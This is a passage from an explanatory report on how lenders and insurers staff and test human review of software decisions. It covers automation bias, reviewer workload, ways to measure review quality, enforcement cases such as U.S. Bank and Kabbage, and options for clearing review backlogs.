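The differences between cases are more useful to a firm than the average. Officers added more when their notes recorded information the software probably didn't have, such as a relative's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town. They also added less when they asked for documents the software had already analysed, so rereading the whole file doesn't necessarily improve a review.

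*The case against sending difficult files to people* is strongest in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance held steady.

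This is a problem for any lender with a review band, which may be sending people the cases they handle worst. But the experiment compared people against software, and a reviewer who sees the software's recommendation may do better than one working without it. A complex file also differs from an incomplete one. An applicant with nine debts and three sources of income has a complex file, and software can probably weigh those figures better than a person can. The near-retiree with the severance payment has a simple file that lacks one important fact, which a phone call would supply.

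*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications in which people and software did better together than either did alone. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the software's reasons. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the software was usually right, and that the gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not override the software much more often, but they chose better cases to override, particularly those in which the reasons seemed inconsistent. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed with the software too often made decisions worse.

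### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is trusting software's output too much. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the software's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgment. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that reviewers can ignore much of the software's good advice and still adopt its discriminatory biases.

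Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). In the bankers' task, which imitated lending, members of the public acted as borrowers. Each had received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which was then tripled, and had decided how much to pay back. Each banker chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how much one of the chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff chose between people who had competed at adding numbers.

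Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from "generic" software, which favoured men and Germans, or from "fair" software, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic and fair software equally, but not very much. Even when the software clearly recommended one candidate, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. The generic software still influenced them. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic software favoured men. The fair software removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

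Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. For a lender, the more important result is probably that the professionals often disagreed with the software but did not cancel out its bias. The experiment was a game with small stakes, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a bank. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

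The German interviews suggest why reviewers in similar jobs may behave differently. Züger and colleagues report that a reviewer may take more risks if a bonus depends on the amount lent rather than on accuracy. A reviewer who fears punishment for a mistaken override may stick to the recommendation. Some staff also overestimated the software, calling it AI when their managers said it followed fixed rules.

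Experience can help or mislead an adviser. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business because another firm in its industry had once defaulted. Züger and colleagues did not measure the quality of decisions, so a lender can use their interviews to decide what to look for, but not to judge how much each factor matters.

Better software may make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which people have less reason to pay attention as the software improves, so a firm can get worse results overall from a better system. The paper is about recruitment, so it is only an analogy for lending. Still, a lender that upgrades its scoring software should check whether its reviewers still catch the same share of the remaining errors.

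### What a heavy workload does

Chen and colleagues also provide direct evidence on workload. The officers approved the most loans between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon. In those hours their contribution was 0.233 percentage points lower than at other times. They added 0.209% on average, so by rough arithmetic they added about 0.27% at other times and 0.04% in the busiest hours. The drop was larger on working days around national holidays, at about 0.38 points.

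Chen and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue, but haste seems at least as plausible, because the officers start at eight and are unlikely to be exhausted by ten. The company also did not assign applications to hours at random, so the busy hours may have brought different cases. Both effects appeared only in the second half of 2024, after the company began to count defaults as well as approvals when assessing its officers.

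Pressure to keep up with colleagues reduced officers' contribution more than busy hours did. The company displays each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. When officers had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, their contribution was about 0.7 percentage points lower. This implies that they added roughly 0.5% when keeping up and lost about 0.2% when behind, so the company would have done better to follow the software in the second case. Displaying the size of the backlog and ranking reviewers by cases closed may have the same effect.

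Pressure can also push reviewers towards refusal. The busy mortgage lenders that Jo and Liu studied refused more applicants without choosing better borrowers. The Chinese officers had targets for approvals, while a mortgage officer can finish a difficult file sooner by refusing it. Hurried reviewers are therefore likely to favour whichever answer is quicker or better rewarded.

The invented lender can estimate how much money it would lose by rushing reviews. In its busy month, reviewers receive 190 cases a day but can properly decide only 160. Cutting the time per case from 45 minutes to 38 would stop the backlog from growing. Suppose the average case in the band has an avoidable loss of $500, and the shorter reviews prevent 8% of it instead of 10%. Then 160 careful reviews would prevent $8,000 of losses a day, and 190 hurried ones would prevent $7,600. The lender might still accept the shorter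 reviews if delays were costing it more than $400 a day, but it can't make that comparison without measuring how accuracy changes with speed.

### Whether a flawed check is better than none

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. If people can't reliably catch the software's errors, the rule protects nobody but gives institutions an excuse to use software they couldn't otherwise defend. Ineffective review may still reassure the public. Züger and colleagues cite research showing that people initially trust a decision more when a human takes part in it.

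Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. That seems to conflict with the loan experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which seeing the reasons helped. Explanations may help only people who know enough about the case to notice when an explanation makes no sense.

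Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that institutions should test human oversight and stop relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or adds to it. This proposal answers Green's objection only if the institution is willing to act on a bad result.

Others defend oversight for reasons besides accuracy. *Better together* connects it with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. A refused applicant may value being heard by a person, which a test of error rates would miss. But the applicant would have little reason to value this if the reviewer could not change the decision.

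Green's argument is strongest against nominal review, but it doesn't by itself justify removing reviewers. If tests show that reviewers miss the software's errors, removing the reviewers would save their salaries but leave applicants with the same flawed decisions. A lender has a case for reducing review only if it also shows that the software decides those applications well enough alone.

### The loans that were never made

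Lenders have trouble proving either point because refused applicants leave no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

The same records can therefore result from reviewers who pick safer borrowers or from software that overestimates risk. Of 100 applicants like the one who scored 61, the lender's reviewers approve 19, and one of those defaults. The software predicted that 14 of the 100 would default, so the reviewers seem to have picked unusually safe borrowers. But if only five of the 100 would default, approving 19 at random would also lead to about one default.

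| Out of 100 similar applicants (all figures invented) | If 14 would default | If 5 would default |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that reviewers approve | 19 | 19 |
| Defaults among those loans | 1 | 1 |
| Lender's gain from the 19 loans, before review costs | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Lender's gain from approving all 100 | −$24,000 | $30,000 |

The reviewers are valuable if 14 would default, but if only five would, they add nothing and the lender is turning away dozens of good customers. The lender can't tell which is the case without knowing how the other 81 would have repaid.

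The studies of lending have the same gap. The Chinese company must delete the data of applicants it rejects, so Chen and colleagues analyse only approved loans. They argue that this doesn't distort their comparison, because officers rarely reject an applicant whom the software would accept, so almost all the missing applicants are ones whom both would reject. Even so, nobody can check whether those rejections were right.

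A lender can fill the gap by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If the software's 14% is right, these loans would lose an average of $363 each, and some borrowers would end up with debts they can't repay. The lender should therefore keep the sample small and exclude anyone it expects the loan to harm badly.

The lender can also compare its own reviewers. Suppose it assigns files at random, and strict reviewers approve 19 of every 100 applicants, of whom one defaults, while lenient reviewers approve 30, of whom two default. The 11 extra loans bring one extra default and earn $600 in total, so the lender could reasonably ask the strict reviewers to approve a few more applicants. This reasoning works only if the lenient reviewers approve roughly the same people as the strict ones, plus some others. If they choose quite different people, the lender can learn little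 about the 11 extra loans from the comparison.

To find out whether reviewers beat the software, the lender doesn't need to know what would have happened to everyone it refused. It can send some cases in the band to reviewers at random, let the software decide the rest, and compare profit per applicant. A refused applicant counts as zero in both groups. (In the EU, the lender would need one of the legal exceptions for the decisions it left to software.)

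For applicants like the one who scored 61, a review gains the lender only $9 on average after costs, while single results range from a $600 profit to a $5,400 loss. The lender would therefore need about 17,000 such applicants to distinguish that gain from chance. Collecting them would take more than 100 working days, even if it used every applicant in its review band, and it would then have to wait for the loans to mature.

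### Quicker checks on review quality

**Review time** is available as soon as a case closes. A reviewer who closes a case in two minutes when it should take 45 has probably not examined it. A long review time proves much less, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. The lender should compare similar cases, because checking a missing signature takes less work than checking a doubtful income. It should also plot review times against the length of the queue. If the typical time falls whenever the queue grows, reviewers are adjusting their standard to the workload.

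**The override rate** is simple to calculate, but people can easily misread it. Suppose four reviewers each handle the same 1,000 cases, and the software's recommendation is wrong in 100 of them.

| Reviewer (all figures invented) | Override rate | Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that create one | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Picks cases carefully | 5% | 45 | 5 | 60 |
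| Picks cases at random | 5% | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Overrides often | 20% | 90 | 110 | 120 |

The careful reviewer and the random one override decisions at the same rate, but the careful one removes 40 errors while the random one adds 40. The reviewer with the highest override rate corrects the most mistakes but still leaves the lender worse off than with no review. A target for overrides would make this problem worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random. An override rate close to zero is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the review is in name only.

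**Planted cases** show how many errors reviewers catch, which the override rate can't. The lender invents applications with known faults and mixes them into the queue. For example, the software recommends refusing one applicant because it missed a severance payment explained in an attached letter, and recommends approving another although the bank statement contradicts the stated income. The cases should include both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, so that a reviewer who is suspicious of everybody doesn't score well.

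A contradiction between two documents makes a better planted case than an old loan because it has a clear answer. Approving a loan that later defaulted may still have been sensible at the time, so a reviewer who approves it again hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

A few planted cases aren't enough to measure how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch eight out of ten, their true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. If they catch 80 out of 100, it is probably between 71% and 87%. A hundred planted cases would cost $4,500 in reviewers' time. The lender can also use them to measure automation bias by giving two groups of reviewers the same invented file with opposite recommendations. If 70% of reviewers approve it when the software recommends approval and 40% when it recommends denial, the recommendation alone is changing three decisions in ten.

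In a **blind second review**, another reviewer decides a real application without seeing the first decision or the software's recommendation. Frequent disagreement shows that the outcome depends on who reviews the case. Agreement is harder to interpret. Two reviewers who each approved 19% of applicants at random would still agree on 69% of them, mostly because both would usually refuse. They can also share a mistaken belief, such as the one about an industry where a firm once defaulted. A senior reviewer should therefore examine some of the cases where the first two agreed, as well as those where they disagreed.

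A busy lender has little time for these checks. At 95% utilisation, the invented lender has eight spare reviews a day, and second reviews of one case in 20 would use nearly all of them. Managers will want to suspend the checks during a backlog, but then they would learn only how reviewers perform in quiet weeks. The lender should instead split its planted cases between quiet and busy periods. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 in quiet weeks and 65 out of 100 in busy ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the lender can estimate the cost of rushed reviews.

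## What happened when firms fitted review to the staff they had

Firms under pressure have sometimes stopped checking what their reviews missed because the results were bad. U.S. Bank spent five years testing what its escalation thresholds missed, and the tests kept finding suspicious transactions that nobody had investigated. In April 2012 the bank ended the tests and left the thresholds in place.

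The bank's investigators were looking for signs of money laundering, not deciding loan applications or insurance claims. The law differs too, since a US bank must report suspicious transactions, while a US lender may usually let software decide a doubtful application. But the process was similar in that software flagged cases, people examined them, and a threshold determined how many they saw.

### U.S. Bank: official findings

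The bank's investigators examined alerts from its software and filed suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and still only 30 in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets. In 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work expected alerts to rise by 47% and inquiries from law enforcement to more than double. The bank also paid its investigators less than competitors did, and some left to join those competitors.

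The bank limited the alerts instead of hiring enough people. It had 22 rules for detecting suspicious patterns and capped alerts from the six that produced the most. It also blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked.

A cap prevents a backlog from forming, whatever the number of cases. The invented lender's busy month left a backlog of 600 cases. If the lender had capped reviews at the 160 a day its staff could handle and let software decide the rest, it would have had no backlog. But software would have decided 600 applications that the lender's own rules reserved for a person. In a busier month the cap would remove more cases, and the queue would look the same. (All the lender's figures are invented.)

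Several people at U.S. Bank objected to the limits. In December 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and would soon have to examine more alerts. He asked again in April 2010 to discuss hiring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's federal supervisor, warned several times against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2013, employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the limits among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them.

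The clearest warning came from below-threshold tests, which the bank's investigators ran from 2007 on alerts that fell just short of the limits. In November 2011, staff reported that half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The share among all suppressed alerts was probably lower, because the most suspicious ones should be closest to the limit. Even so, half was enough to show that the threshold was too high. Some employees wanted to lower it. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they showed a continuing problem.

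Later checks gave similar results to the tests. In about 2014, a consultant examined 68 accounts that had fallen below the alert limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them. The bank also re-examined old transactions and filed 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, on activity it had missed because alerts were suppressed. It searched only selected six-month periods, so there was probably more such activity than it reported. The reports record suspicions, and not all of the reported activity will have been criminal.

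In February 2018, FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million. It agreed to treat the penalty as paid if the bank sent $70 million to the Treasury and its parent company met its obligations under a separate agreement with prosecutors, which included forfeiting $528 million. The OCC imposed another $75 million. The penalties also covered other failings, such as leaving some money transfers out of the monitoring system, so they don't show how much the caps alone cost the bank.

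Thirty more investigators at $150,000 a year each (an invented figure) would have cost $22.5 million over five years, about a third of what the bank paid to the Treasury alone, though the bank might have needed more than 30.

FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him they considered the capped system inadequate. FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for the same practice.

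### Kabbage: settled allegations and an open lawsuit

The next three firms arranged loans under the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created in 2020 to help small businesses pay their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders approved the loans, and the federal Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them and paid the lenders a fee for each. A lender that followed the program's rules bore almost none of the loss if a borrower committed fraud. Lenders therefore had good reason to approve loans quickly and little financial reason to pay for careful review.

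Kabbage, an online lender in Atlanta, approved more than $7 billion of these loans in 2020. Its risk and account review teams shrank from 84 employees in April to 42 by June, according to a staff report by the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Kabbage outsourced work to temporary contractors, so the number of people reviewing applications may not have halved.

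*The United States' Complaint in Intervention* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), filed against three former Kabbage executives, alleges that the company also loosened its thresholds. In April 2020 it stopped using its main fraud check, a tool for viewing applicants' bank accounts, partly to reduce the number of applications that needed manual review. In June it lowered the identity score an applicant needed to avoid review, although a company lawyer had questioned such low scores in April. Kabbage later announced that it had processed more than 75% of its approved applications without human review.

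According to the complaint, staff warned Kabbage repeatedly. In April, its head of fraud proposed that software should decline applicants with low identity scores so that reviewers could concentrate on less risky ones. A colleague replied that this would stop 45% to 50% of applications, and the company did not adopt the idea. It dismissed the head of fraud later that month. In May, her successor reported that the six or seven fraud analysts could not keep up with the cases referred to them.

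Her proposal would also have loosened review, but in favor of refusal. She had data suggesting that about a quarter of applications were fraudulent, which one executive refused to believe. If both estimates were right, more than four in ten of the applicants her rule stopped would have been honest. The rule would have saved public money by refusing many small businesses that the program was meant to help.

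By August 2020, according to the complaint, Kabbage's staff had reviewed about 70,000 suspicious cases in which they were unable to confirm or rule out fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice blames this partly on Kabbage's decision to collect too few documents from applicants. Adding reviewers would have helped only if they had also had better evidence to review.

A consultant for Kabbage tested ten approved loans that spring. One had failed the automated check of the business's identity, and three lacked required documents. The consultant still concluded that the company complied overall with the program's limited rules, but ten loans are too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

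By early July, Kabbage was introducing manual review of loans above $150,000, about a month after a manager had suggested something similar. At the end of July it added a check for applicants who submitted nearly identical tax forms. The 2020 round of lending closed on 8 August, so these changes came too late for most of the loans.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Kabbage alleges that the company "knowingly set substandard fraud check thresholds" and reduced its fraud review staff. Kabbage, which sold most of its assets in October 2020 and filed for bankruptcy two years later, did not admit liability. The government received a $56.7 million claim in the bankruptcy for the alleged conduct, within a total of up to $120 million that also covered inflated loan amounts. It may collect less because it has to share the remaining money with other creditors.

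The case against the three executives is separate, and the account of the lowered identity scores comes from that lawsuit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Joins Lawsuit Against Former Executives of Kabbage Inc*, an announcement last updated in February 2025, describes the claims as allegations only, with no determination of liability. Kabbage's president told staff in July 2020 that the company was doing everything the SBA asked and more, and others there blamed the SBA's rules for the fraud.

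### Blueacorn and Bluevine: a congressional investigation

Blueacorn processed loan applications for lenders. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the company reviewed 1.7 million loans with one direct employee and a large number of contractors. Blueacorn could have afforded more staff. It received more than $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million, less than 1% of that, on preventing fraud.

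One of its contractors was Elev8 Advisors, a small consultancy. Its co-owner supervised a group of reviewers and also received the applications they suspected of fraud. A former contractor said the co-owner had told reviewers they were sending her too many. In a message to a colleague, the co-owner wrote that she had been the fraud team while also running the processing team.

Blueacorn then told reviewers in a written guide that they were marking too many documents as fraudulent. The guide told them to accept a document if they had doubts but weren't certain, and to flag only extremely obvious fraud, such as an application from "Ronald McDonald". This loosened the review, since fewer cases reached the people responsible for investigating fraud.

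Reviewers also had very little time for each application. One anonymous former contractor gave a figure of under 30 seconds, though other accounts suggest a somewhat slower pace.

| Source of the figure | Expected pace | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| Former contractor, speaking anonymously | "Less than 30 seconds" each | Under 30 seconds |
| Former reviewer, in a complaint to the SBA's inspector general | 30 to 40 an hour | 90 seconds to 2 minutes |
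| President of another review contractor, in emails | 40 an hour | 90 seconds |
| Elev8's co-owner, in instructions to reviewers | At least one every 2 minutes | 2 minutes at most |

Two minutes is hardly enough time to compare a tax form with a bank statement and an identity document, though it might be enough to notice that the form is missing. Several former reviewers said that when they raised concerns about suspicious applications, managers told them to keep pushing applications through.

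Blueacorn replied that individual reviewers could spot only the crudest fake documents and that specialist teams were better equipped to find fraud. That may be true, but the specialists saw only applications that someone had already flagged, so they could not catch what the first reviewers had learned to let through. Another layer of checks began in June 2021, after the program had ended.

The investigation did not measure how many of the hurried reviews were wrong, but it found that criminals had noticed the weak controls. In a group conversation that police in Florida obtained, one gang member said he used Blueacorn for fraud. Dionne and colleagues argued that investigating more claims deters fraud, and weak review seems to have encouraged it here. A lender that uses its past applicants to estimate the cost of a looser threshold may therefore underestimate it, because the change can attract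 worse applicants.

In June 2025, a federal jury convicted one of Blueacorn's founders of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The case concerned false loan applications, so the verdict doesn't mean that the speed of review was illegal.

Bluevine, a California company, had the same surge in demand and also approved many fraudulent applications at first. Its partner Celtic Bank, which had to answer to federal regulators, tracked the frauds and pressed Bluevine to improve. Around June 2020, Bluevine added new software and more manual review. Celtic estimated that 8.54% of the money in Bluevine's first loans to businesses had gone to fraudulent borrowers, compared with 0.08% in the second loans some businesses later received.

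The improvement is probably real but smaller than these figures imply. Borrowers returning for a second loan had already passed one set of checks, and Celtic made the estimate in April 2021, when some frauds in the newer loans may not yet have been discovered. Bluevine also introduced the software and the manual checks together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. In a test on past applications, the new checks would have caught 78% of the frauds that Bluevine had already identified, but the test couldn't measure how many of the undetected frauds they would have caught.

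### Cigna and UnitedHealth: press reports and lawsuits

In the health insurance cases, the concern is that patients were wrongly refused payment or care. The evidence comes mainly from journalists and people suing the companies, and both companies dispute it.

Cigna, a US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check whether the treatment on a claim matches the diagnosis. If it doesn't, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they had signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

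At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours of doctors' time. Even a brief review of five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full-time for two months.

Cigna replied that the reporting misrepresented a simple tool for paying doctors faster. It said PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost treatments, does not use artificial intelligence, and runs after the patient has been treated, so it does not deny anyone care. The last point is fair, but a patient may still receive the bill. If the check is so simple that a doctor has nothing to add, Cigna could defend automating it. But the doctor's signature would then be nominal review, and patients would be wrong to take it as a medical judgment on their case.

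Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it had happened, so the ruling did not determine how Cigna's doctors had worked.

In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in Minnesota over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. They allege that the company relied on these estimates instead of doctors' judgment to end payment too early, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases, so the 90% isn't the software's error rate. It does suggest that some patients who didn't appeal would have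 won.

The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate. If so, staff had little freedom to override the estimate, however much time they had. There is no good evidence that UnitedHealth adopted the software because of a staff shortage, so this is a weaker example of fitting review to capacity than the others.

UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps plan patients' care and does not decide coverage. It says its medical staff make those decisions under the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. In February 2025, the judge allowed the families' claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed and dismissed the rest, in a ruling that also left the facts undecided.

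A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process in those years, but the timing doesn't prove that automation caused the rise. Some of the additional refusals may also have been correct, but someone would have to review a sample of the files again to find out.

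### Keeping the standard and letting cases wait

A firm can also keep its thresholds and let the queue grow. Bluevine's tighter controls flagged more suspected fraud cases than the company could promptly investigate. Celtic relied on Bluevine's summaries of these cases for its reports to the authorities. The summaries came late, so the bank missed the 30-day legal deadline for reporting, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

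The harm can be much worse when people are waiting for money. New Zealand's Earthquake Commission, a public insurer that covered homes against natural disasters, had 22 staff when a series of earthquakes began in the Canterbury region in September 2010. It received more than 400,000 claims, over 18,000 per employee. It could not leave them to software, because someone usually has to inspect a damaged house.

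The Commission expanded to more than a thousand people, but it had to recruit and train them while claims were arriving. A public inquiry led by Dame Silvia Cartwright reported in 2020 that the Commission had been poorly prepared for a disaster on this scale. Homeowners described long delays, repeated assessments and repairs that had to be redone. Some claims were still open almost ten years after the first earthquake.

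With less thorough inspections, the Commission might have paid many of these people sooner, but it might also have missed damage under floors and in foundations, which is easy to overlook and expensive to repair. Its experience supports arranging extra inspectors before a disaster, because once the claims arrived it could only choose between delaying payments and risking missed damage.

### What enforcement records leave out

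U.S. Bank's managers knew about the problem from their own staff and their own tests. The allegations against Kabbage and the accounts from Blueacorn's reviewers describe a similar situation, in which the people closest to the cases objected early but managers were more interested in how many cases were processed. Much of the harm fell on people outside the firms. Taxpayers covered the fraudulent pandemic loans, and criminals whom U.S. Bank failed to report could go on moving money.

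These cases can't show how often loosening thresholds causes harm. Investigators look for firms where something has gone wrong, so they rarely examine lenders that narrowed their review band without trouble. In an invented example, 100 lenders loosen their thresholds and ten cause serious harm. If investigators examine eight of those ten and only one of the other 90, eight of their nine cases will involve serious harm, although the true rate is one in ten.

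The cases also do not isolate the effect of the threshold. Blueacorn combined loose thresholds with untrained reviewers, payment by volume and a founder who was committing fraud. An honest lender that made the same change to its thresholds might do far less damage.

Better evidence would come from firms that loosened a threshold, tested the cases that no longer went to review and found few mistakes. These firms have little reason to publish their tests, and a supervisor would normally see them only by asking.

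## Choosing a response when the queue outgrows the staff

The invented lender ends its busy month with 600 undecided cases in its review queue. Applications are back to normal, so 152 cases arrive for review each day. Its 20 reviewers can decide 160 a day. The lender can let the backlog shrink by eight cases a day, add reviewers, narrow the review band so that fewer cases arrive, or cut each review from 45 minutes to 30.

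| Response (all figures invented) | Cases arriving per day | Reviewer capacity per day | Working days to clear the backlog | Total waiting, in case-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 152 | 160 | 75 | 22,500 |
| Add four reviewers | 152 | 192 | 15 | 4,500 |
| Narrow the review band | 100 | 160 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Cut reviews to 30 minutes | 152 | 240 | About 7 | About 2,050 |

A case-day is one case waiting for one working day. The two quickest responses both reduce how much a person examines, so speed can't be the only criterion for choosing between responses.

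### Waiting or adding reviewers

Waiting is worth considering, even though 75 days sounds long, because a new case waits less than four working days, and the wait gets shorter as the backlog shrinks.

Four extra reviewers at $360 a day each would cost $21,600 over 15 days and save 18,000 case-days, which works out to $1.20 per case-day. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how many applicants withdraw while they wait. The lender earns an average of $54, before review costs, from each reviewed applicant like the one who scored 61, so the extra reviewers pay for themselves if more than about 2% of waiting applicants withdraw each day. The lender can count withdrawals, but that count doesn't include the harm to applicants who stay in the queue, such as going without a car for a week.

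The 15-day estimate also depends on the new reviewers being useful immediately. If recruits need 30 working days of training, the backlog will have fallen to 360 before they decide their first case, and it will clear on day 39. For a backlog of this size, the lender needs people who already know the work, such as former reviewers now in other departments. It could also use overtime. If each of the 20 reviewers worked 90 minutes more a day, they would decide the same 40 extra cases, at a cost of about $30,000 over 15 days at time and a half, although tired reviewers may miss more.

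### Changing the order of the queue

Reordering the queue adds no capacity, but it changes who waits. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule for content moderation in which reviewers next take a case from the type k with the largest value of:

μₖ × Qₖ

Here μₖ (mu) is the rate at which reviewers finish cases of type k, and Qₖ is the number of those cases waiting. Within each type, reviewers take the oldest case first.

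Suppose the lender's backlog contains 400 files from salaried applicants, which take 30 minutes each, and 200 from self-employed applicants, which take 75 minutes each. A reviewer can finish 12 salaried files a day or 4.8 self-employed ones. The score is 12 × 400 = 4,800 for the salaried files and 4.8 × 200 = 960 for the self-employed ones, so reviewers would work only on salaried files until about 80 of them were left.

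Putting quick files first shortens the average wait. If reviewers finished every salaried file before starting on the others, the average for these 600 cases would fall from 1.9 working days to 1.5. But the self-employed would wait 2.7 days on average, and much longer if newly arriving salaried files also went ahead of them. Mortgage lenders short of staff made a similar choice when they favoured refinancing over home purchases. To avoid this, a lender can put the cases closest to their legal deadline first and take the rest in order of arrival.

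### Limiting new applications

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that receive more submissions than they can review, describes a backlog with a simple equation:

tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + work admitted − reviewer capacity

If capacity is fixed, an institution can limit the backlog only by controlling how much work it admits. One proposal attaches an extra cost to submissions beyond a set allowance and adjusts it like a road congestion charge. The route for these extra submissions also has limited capacity, so a second queue can form there.

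A general limit on applications is very expensive for a lender. To clear the backlog in 15 days without new staff, the lender would have to cut review cases by 32 a day. Only 152 of every 1,000 applications fall in the review band, so it would have to turn away about 210 applications a day. Software would have approved about 126 of them. If each of those loans earns $300 on average, the lender gives up nearly $38,000 a day, compared with $1,440 for four reviewers.

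A limit aimed only at people likely to need review, such as the self-employed, would cost less, but it would amount to refusing them without reading their applications. Telling people before they apply how long a review currently takes is a milder way to reduce demand.

### Having a second AI system prepare the files

Some lenders use AI to assemble loan files but leave the decision to a person. At Univest Bank in the eastern US, the software pieces together complex tax returns for mortgage staff (WTOP News, *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*, 2026). *AI in mortgages* (Alba, 2026) describes AI agents that extract income, employment and credit data and enter them in the application form. It also cites a survey by Stratmor Group, a mortgage consultancy, in which 38% of lenders reported using AI or machine learning in 2024, up from 15% in 2023. Those figures aren't limited to tools for reviewers.

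*Loyola Adds AI Assist Button to Mortgage LOS* (2026), a press release from the vendor Loyola AI, claims that the company's tools save lenders about an hour per loan and let them make up to 40% more loans without adding staff, but it doesn't explain how the company measured either figure.

An hour saved in preparing a file can reappear later as an hour spent correcting it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that AI assistance relieves an overloaded queue only if:

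review time + (chance of a missed error × time to correct it) < time without AI

Suppose AI preparation cuts the lender's reviews to 30 minutes, but one file in ten comes back and takes another hour. The average is then 36 minutes, so reviewers can decide 200 cases a day and clear the backlog in 12.5 days. If one file in four comes back, the average is 45 minutes and the preparation saves no review time.

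Enough files must also go through the AI system. In the busy month, 190 files a day required 8,550 minutes of work, but the reviewers had only 7,200 minutes, so the lender needed to save 1,350. Using the system on every file would have saved nine minutes each, or 1,710 in total. The lender would therefore have had to use it on at least 79% of files to prevent the backlog.

Occasional long corrections also make waits less predictable. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance lengthens the average wait when utilisation without AI is below about 76% and shortens it above that level, so the lender, at 95%, would have a shorter average wait. But this is a theoretical model of a single team handling one task at a time, and it hasn't been fitted to a lender's records.

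If the second system recommends a decision as well as preparing the file, for example by writing "decline: income too low", a reviewer who reads only that line is reviewing the case in name only. The lender should test the system on files with known faults before relying on it. Testing takes reviewers' time, so a backlog is a bad time to start.

### Making each review shorter

A 30-minute review would probably lose most of the phone calls, document requests and written reasons.

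Raising the pace from eight to 12 cases a day cuts the cost of a review from $45 to $30. The best case to review is an applicant with a 10% chance of default, where the avoidable loss is $540. Even there, the shorter review must remove at least 5.6% of the avoidable loss (30/540) to cover its cost. It must remove 7.2% to match the $9 gain from a full review of the same applicant.

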